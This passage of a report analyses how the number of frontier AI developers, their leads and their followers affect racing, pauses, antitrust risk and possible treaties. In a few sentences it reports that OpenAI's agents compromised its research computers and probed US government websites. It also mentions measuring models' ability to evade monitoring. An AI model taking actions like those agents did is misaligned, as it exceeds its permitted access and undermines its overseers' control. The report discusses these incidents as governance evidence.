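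The last row matters most when copying is getting cheaper. Halving the value of a head start reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs. In the extreme case where every lab publishes all its findings at once, no lab can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real copying takes months and also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Still, the model suggests that followers could make leaders less reckless, even though they also spread dangerous abilities more widely.

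### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, started from a choice between two actions. A company can develop AI responsibly ("cooperate") or cut corners ("defect"). If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

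Here a is what the company gets if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. Cooperation is therefore more likely when companies trust each other (high p), gain a lot from joint restraint (high a), lose little if the other cheats (high b), gain little by cheating (low c), and would both do badly if neither cooperated (low d).

The number of companies affects p, the chance that everyone else will cooperate, because one cheat can be enough to spoil an agreement. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if p is at least 50 per cent. If rivals decide independently, a company with one rival needs 50 per cent confidence in it. A company with two rivals needs about 71 per cent confidence in each, rising to about 87 per cent with five rivals and 93 per cent with nine.

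Having few developers does little for safety unless someone enforces the rules, and enforcement also reduces the harm from having many. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation schemes. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects power plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, likely in part because a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties. Drug companies also race one another to market, but regulation and lawsuits make it expensive to sell an unsafe drug, so an industry with many firms can still be fairly safe.

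Experiments suggest that a company's position in the race matters too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. The rules of a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) show why playing unsafe is tempting for someone who is behind. A safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, so a player five steps behind a safe opponent can catch up in ten rounds by playing unsafe every time. These players risked only points in a game, so their choices are weak evidence of what a company's board would do. But they suggest a danger that race models can miss. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is far behind has no reason to take risks if everyone's capability is public, whereas real people who are behind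 seem to take more.

### Four market structures compared

| Structure | Who must agree | Who can check | What a defector gains | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Only the developer itself | Its own staff, and any outsiders whom it or a government lets in | Extra profit from ignoring its own rules, but no rival's customers | Nobody can replace it or stand up to it |
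| A few equals | All of them | One another, and evaluators they share | A lead over close rivals, which could be worth a great deal | They may also agree on prices |
| Many equals | Nearly all of them | Only a well-staffed regulator | Little if copying is fast, a lot if it is slow | More models that could each cause an accident |
| A few leaders and many followers | The leaders for new abilities, and everyone for abilities that followers already have | Evaluators at the leaders, but often nobody at followers abroad | A longer lead for a leader, or a place at the frontier for a follower | Followers may catch up while the leaders hold back |

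A single developer has nobody to race, but it would still take more risk than the public would want. Suppose success is worth $1 trillion to the company and $9 trillion to everyone else, and a disaster would cost the company $1 trillion and everyone else $99 trillion. The company profits on average from going ahead as long as the risk of disaster is below 50 per cent. Counting everyone's gains and losses together, the project is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 9 per cent. Merging all the leading developers would therefore end the race, but most of the reason for regulation would remain.

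**A few equal developers** can monitor one another, and three of them need a discount factor of only 0.67 to sustain cooperation, but every one of them has to agree. In Gan's three-lab model, if one lab alone slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only a little, and the risk falls by just 27 per cent as much as it would under a rule binding all three. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among three dominant firms to delay their products can look like a cartel. American authorities judge joint research and standard-setting case by case, so shared safety tests would be easier to defend than shared limits on output.

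**Many equals** would need a discount factor of at least 0.9 to sustain cooperation on safety if there were ten of them, and a lot of trust. They could hardly police one another, so safety would depend on a regulator, as it does with drugs. But customers could easily switch if one company's model turned out to be unsafe.

Today there are a few leading developers and many followers. Who has to sign an agreement depends on what it covers. Only the three leaders would have to sign a rule about abilities that no model has yet. About eleven developers would have to sign a rule about abilities that the best models had a year ago, which raises the required discount factor to 0.91, and that rule would also have to cover everyone who has downloaded open weights. Cheaper copying adds mainly followers, so it makes a rule about year-old abilities much harder to sign and a rule about new abilities only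 slightly harder. Whether the leaders could keep to a rule about new abilities while followers caught up is a separate problem.

### Why concentration is itself a danger

Having fewer developers is not always safer. A company that alone controlled the most capable AI would have extraordinary power over its customers, and perhaps over its government, which would depend on it for the technology and the expertise to judge it. The company's interests would not always match the public's. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points to social media companies that knew their platforms could harm users' mental health and played down the risk. If there are several developers, a government can at least buy from a different one.

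Relying on one supplier also means one mistake can affect everybody. In July 2024, a failure at the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airlines, hospitals and government agencies. A flaw in the only leading AI model could similarly disrupt every business that used it. Corrigan adds that if a few developers built nearly identical models, those models would share weaknesses and blind spots, which he calls a "digital monoculture". Cheap copying may make this worse, because a follower that trains on a leader's outputs can pick up the leader's mistakes. If twenty developers' models all descended from three, they would offer much less protection than twenty models built independently.

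A lone developer would also face less scrutiny. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending each question to whichever of many models suits it best and having separate models judge the answers. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, which the paper cites, a majority of independent judges is right more often than one judge, as long as each is right more than half the time. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 94 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the first few judges, and there is none if the judges all make the same mistakes.

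Several of the paper's writers work for Martian, a company that routes questions to different models, so they have an interest in there being many models. They also argue that dominant developers have a motive to under-report risks so they can release models sooner. That is a real concern, but the motive comes from competing for the market. A company that already dominated the market would be in less of a hurry, though it would have other reasons to hide bad news.

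Monopolies can also neglect their users. AT&T's research laboratory invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but the company kept both off the market because it feared they would hurt its telephone business. An antitrust settlement in 1956 made it license more than 7,800 patents. An AI monopolist could similarly hold back a dangerous model, but it would choose what to withhold based on its own profits, so it might also shelve a useful safety tool.

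These arguments are strongest against having one developer and much weaker against having four instead of ten. A second and third developer give customers an alternative and let outsiders compare developers, but a tenth adds little to either benefit and, in the race models, adds some risk. Corrigan is concerned mainly with innovation and national security, and he cites research suggesting that too much competition can reduce innovation, as can too little.

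### Does the number matter more than everything else?

The number of developers matters, but probably less than how close they are and how much each stands to gain by winning. In the formula s = μ/(e × n), enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. With μ at 4 and ten teams, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Developers could reduce enmity by giving the losers a share of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model to study a promise by developers to share very large profits from AI.

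How close the leading developers are can matter so much that the number of developers makes no difference. If all capabilities are public, two equally capable teams take as many risks as ten teams whose best two are equally capable. Today's three leaders keep changing places, so if one dropped out, the other two would be just as close and safety might not improve. A wide gap would give the leader time for precautions if it chose to use it, but the experiment suggests that the developers who are behind would be tempted to take more risks.

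The number of governments also matters, because a government can force companies to keep an agreement. Every developer near the frontier is in the United States or China. If each country could bind its own companies, an agreement would have only two parties, and the required discount factor would be 0.5 whether there were three companies or twenty.

Two governments may still find it harder to agree than several companies, since no regulator has authority over them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. It also warns that officials who feared falling behind might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI. Secrecy also makes cooperation harder to sustain in the repeated game, because cheating takes longer to detect. Two governments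 that needed three periods to detect it would need a discount factor of 0.79, about the same as five companies that needed one period.

All three leading developers are American, so one government could enforce an agreement among them. A rule that also covered the close followers would need the Chinese government too, because several of them are Chinese.

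## Can leading developers slow down while followers are close behind?

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed part of their work in 2026, but only for weeks at a time, and both are still at the frontier. A longer slowdown would be much harder, because Chinese developers are four to eight months behind and an American company's promise to slow down doesn't bind them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have tried

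In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No safety incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable.

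Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because a company that postpones pretraining can keep looking for better methods. The estimate comes from modelling by the AI Futures Project, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It covers only the training delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it down more.

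The 14-day wait could matter more than the training delay because it recurs with every new model, and each model helps to build the next. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median effects:

| Length of the wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
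| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures are very uncertain. The figures for the longer wait also depend on it starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

OpenAI has paused training more than once, each time after its models misbehaved. On 20 July it found that its agents had compromised its research computers, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold in late August. A month later the company paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after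 agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to pause again.

OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Public rankings don't show a loss, since OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch AI's index in both October and November. But it may have trained the top-scoring models before the pause, in which case any loss would appear later. OpenAI's chips also stayed busy during the pauses. When it restricted some kinds of training in the summer, it moved the computing power to other work, The Next Web reports.

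### How much of a lead does a pause use up?

Suppose a leader is L weeks ahead of its followers and makes no progress at all for P weeks. If a share d of the followers' progress depends on new work by the leader, then:

Lead after the pause = L − (1 − d) × P

With a lead of six months, or 26 weeks, the formula gives these results:

| Length of the pause | Followers keep their pace (d = 0) | Half their progress depends on the leader (d = 0.5) | All of it does (d = 1) |
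|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 20 weeks left | 23 weeks left | 26 weeks left |
| 3 months | 13 weeks left | 19.5 weeks left | 26 weeks left |
| 6 months | No lead left | 13 weeks left | 26 weeks left |

A full six-week pause therefore shortens the lead by nearly a quarter if followers keep their pace, and by about half that much if half their progress comes from copying. Followers that copy also seem to gain on the leader during the pause, because they are still learning from models the leader has already released. They lose that time later, when the leader's next model reaches them six weeks late.

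Anthropic's delay was not a full pause, so it probably reduced the company's lead by much less than a pause would have. If it postponed Anthropic's progress by only two or three days, it used up less than 2 per cent of a six-month lead. But a delay that short also seems nearly useless for safety.

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI, a full six-week pause would use up more than two-thirds of that lead. So for a leader acting alone, the other leaders are a tighter constraint than the followers. If all three leaders paused together, they would stay in the same order, and only the followers would gain on them.

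Anthropic's six-week delay to work on security could be worthwhile even for a company that cared only about winning. If someone stole the weights of its best model, Anthropic would immediately lose its lead over the thief's employer.

A leader can sustain a slight slowdown for much longer than a pause before its followers catch up. A leader that worked at 90 per cent of its followers' pace would lose about five weeks a year, so a six-month lead would last five years. If AI-assisted research has doubled the leader's pace and the followers' pace hasn't changed, the leader could pause for six weeks and make up the loss in the next six.

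Whether this is enough depends on how long safety research takes. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. A leader can probably slow down for six months of necessary work alone or with its closest rivals, but if the work takes five years, the followers need to slow down too.

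### What can an agreement among the leaders delay?

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each build a model in January 2027 that breaks into well-defended computer networks, but agree not to. Followers that are six months behind and don't slow down would build one in July. The agreement would delay the ability by six months, but the first developer to have it would be one that hadn't signed, and it would quite possibly release the model as open weights. The leaders would not delay the ability any further by holding back for longer than six months.

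The followers might need more than six months, because they would have no leader's model to learn from. At the recent rate of progress in algorithms, a follower with an eighth of a leader's budget would need about two years to match today's frontier without learning from the leaders. An agreement might therefore delay a dangerous ability by six months to two years.

A careless release by a follower can also give leaders a reason to relax their own safety rules. OpenAI's safety framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI.

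### Using the lag to prepare defences

Delay is more valuable if defenders use the time. While only a few closed developers have models with a dangerous ability, they can refuse harmful requests and let defenders use the models first. Software companies, for example, can use them to find and fix flaws in their products before an open-weight model can find the same flaws for anyone who downloads it.

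Defenders' time runs from the day they first get the leader's model to the day followers publish an equally capable one. A badly timed pause can shorten it. If the leader pauses for six weeks before building the model and followers don't slow down, defenders have 20 weeks instead of 26. If the leader builds the model on schedule but gives it only to defenders for the first six weeks, defenders have 32 weeks, as long as followers can't start copying it until the general release. Delaying the general release is therefore a better way to give defenders time than delaying the model itself, if the developer can keep the model secure and under control.

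Anthropic did something like this in April, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners. Three months later, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models in government tests of simulated cyberattacks, so defenders had at least a three-month head start on the hardest attacks. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity, the usual head start is six to seven months.

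A six-month lag gives defenders useful time to repair software. If they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, 25 per cent are still vulnerable after four months, 12.5 per cent after six and about 6 per cent after eight. But some hospital and factory equipment can't easily be updated, and preparing vaccines and protective equipment for an engineered disease could take years. Defenders could start on both problems in six months but not finish.

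### Can the companies agree on a limit?

Also on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

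OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and is taken after pretraining but before any later training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, and lower values of either mean better prediction. On OpenAI's private test of computer code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematics problems once it had fallen to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

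Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on this one. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not their levels. A company can also shift its figure by changing how it trains or tests a model. And the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, as these figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) show:

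| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned pretraining losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Pretraining loss would work even less well as a measure for followers. A limit based on it would have treated DeepSeek's R1 as no more capable than V3, the model it was built on. A follower could also take a permitted model and add a leader's skills by distillation.

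Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how a company divides its computing power. Outsiders could use such figures to notice cheating, but publishing too much detail would help followers. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's assessment for that reason.

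Other American leaders have supported slowing down in principle. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They said every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published a first essay on pacing, and within about nine hours Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, publicly agreed with it (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

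The agreement that companies signed was much weaker. On 29 September, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among those that joined a White House accord on "super intelligence". They agreed to voluntary internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's named signatories are American, so it does not cover Moonshot or DeepSeek.

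Earlier efforts to restrain developers have a mixed record. An open letter of March 2023 asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did, and Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI that year. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to hold back models whose risks they couldn't control. They included Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu (Z.ai), as well as the three current leaders. The leaders and Meta published on time, but xAI had only a draft and Zhipu had nothing. Companies have been more willing to write their own rules than to accept a common limit, but even at writing their own rules, the followers did worse than the leaders.

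### Is it legal to slow down together?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own model for any reason, but agreeing with rivals to delay is legally risky.

Six days after the chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down, which they say makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their evidence is public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that coordination would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.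 The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, and publicly endorsing a rival's idea isn't obviously a commitment to act. But the case gives lawyers a good reason to keep the companies from discussing dates or limits.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

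It is reasonable to suspect that leading developers would agree to slow down for profit, since postponing their next models together could save them billions of dollars and let them keep charging for the current ones. But if only the leaders slowed down, followers would catch up and take some of their customers. A pact would protect the leaders' profits much better if they also persuaded the government to hold the followers back.

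Narrower remedies may be enough for some kinds of cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether existing law is enough to distinguish genuine safety work from a cartel, or whether companies need clearer guidance. The Justice Department can say in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, though that wouldn't stop customers from suing. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them. A law that set the pace of development would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company could obey it without making an agreement with the others. It would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary pact.

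### Which rules would reach the followers?

The developers counted in late 2026 allow a rough comparison. The table shows how many of them each kind of rule could bind.

| Type of rule | The 3 leaders | The 6 within six months | The 11 within a year | The 20 releasing notable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the four companies that endorsed slowing in September | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| American law limiting computing power for AI research | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
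| Treaty between the United States and China | 3 | 6 | 11 | 17 |

An agreement among companies is the quickest to make, but it does little about abilities that followers are about to reach. An American law would also cover Meta and several smaller developers, but not the Chinese ones, except where they rent computers in America or need American chips. Neither would affect people who have already downloaded a model's weights.

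A limit on computing power also needs a definition of what counts, or companies will relabel their work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting only the computing used to improve AI capabilities, which would leave companies free to use the rest for safety research or serving customers. Doubtful cases would count as capabilities research. OpenAI's summer restrictions show why the definition has to be broad, since stopping one kind of training freed chips for other work.

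Lifland prefers such caps to blocking individual models that cross a capability threshold. A cap could slow the leaders without affecting followers, even those it legally covered. If the pace of finding new methods grows with the square root of computing power, cutting a leader's research computing by three-quarters would halve that pace. A cut of that size to OpenAI's 2024 budget would leave about $1.25 billion, nearly six times what Z.ai spent in roughly the following year. To slow the followers too, the cap would have to be low enough to restrict them, or the leaders would have to stop releasing models that followers can copy.

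Only a treaty would cover all the close followers, and the United States and China are far from agreeing on one. In September Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei says the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. Neither measure limits what anyone may build. Condon reports that Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot.

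Lifland proposes that American developers pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would also seek coordination with China, but without a pause, and he would keep export controls on chips to protect the lead in the meantime. A pause might make an American offer more credible, but the lead is short compared with the time such talks can take. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons began in November 1969 and produced an agreement in May 1972. If American developers stopped completely for that long and Chinese ones kept their pace, a six-month lead would become a two-year deficit.
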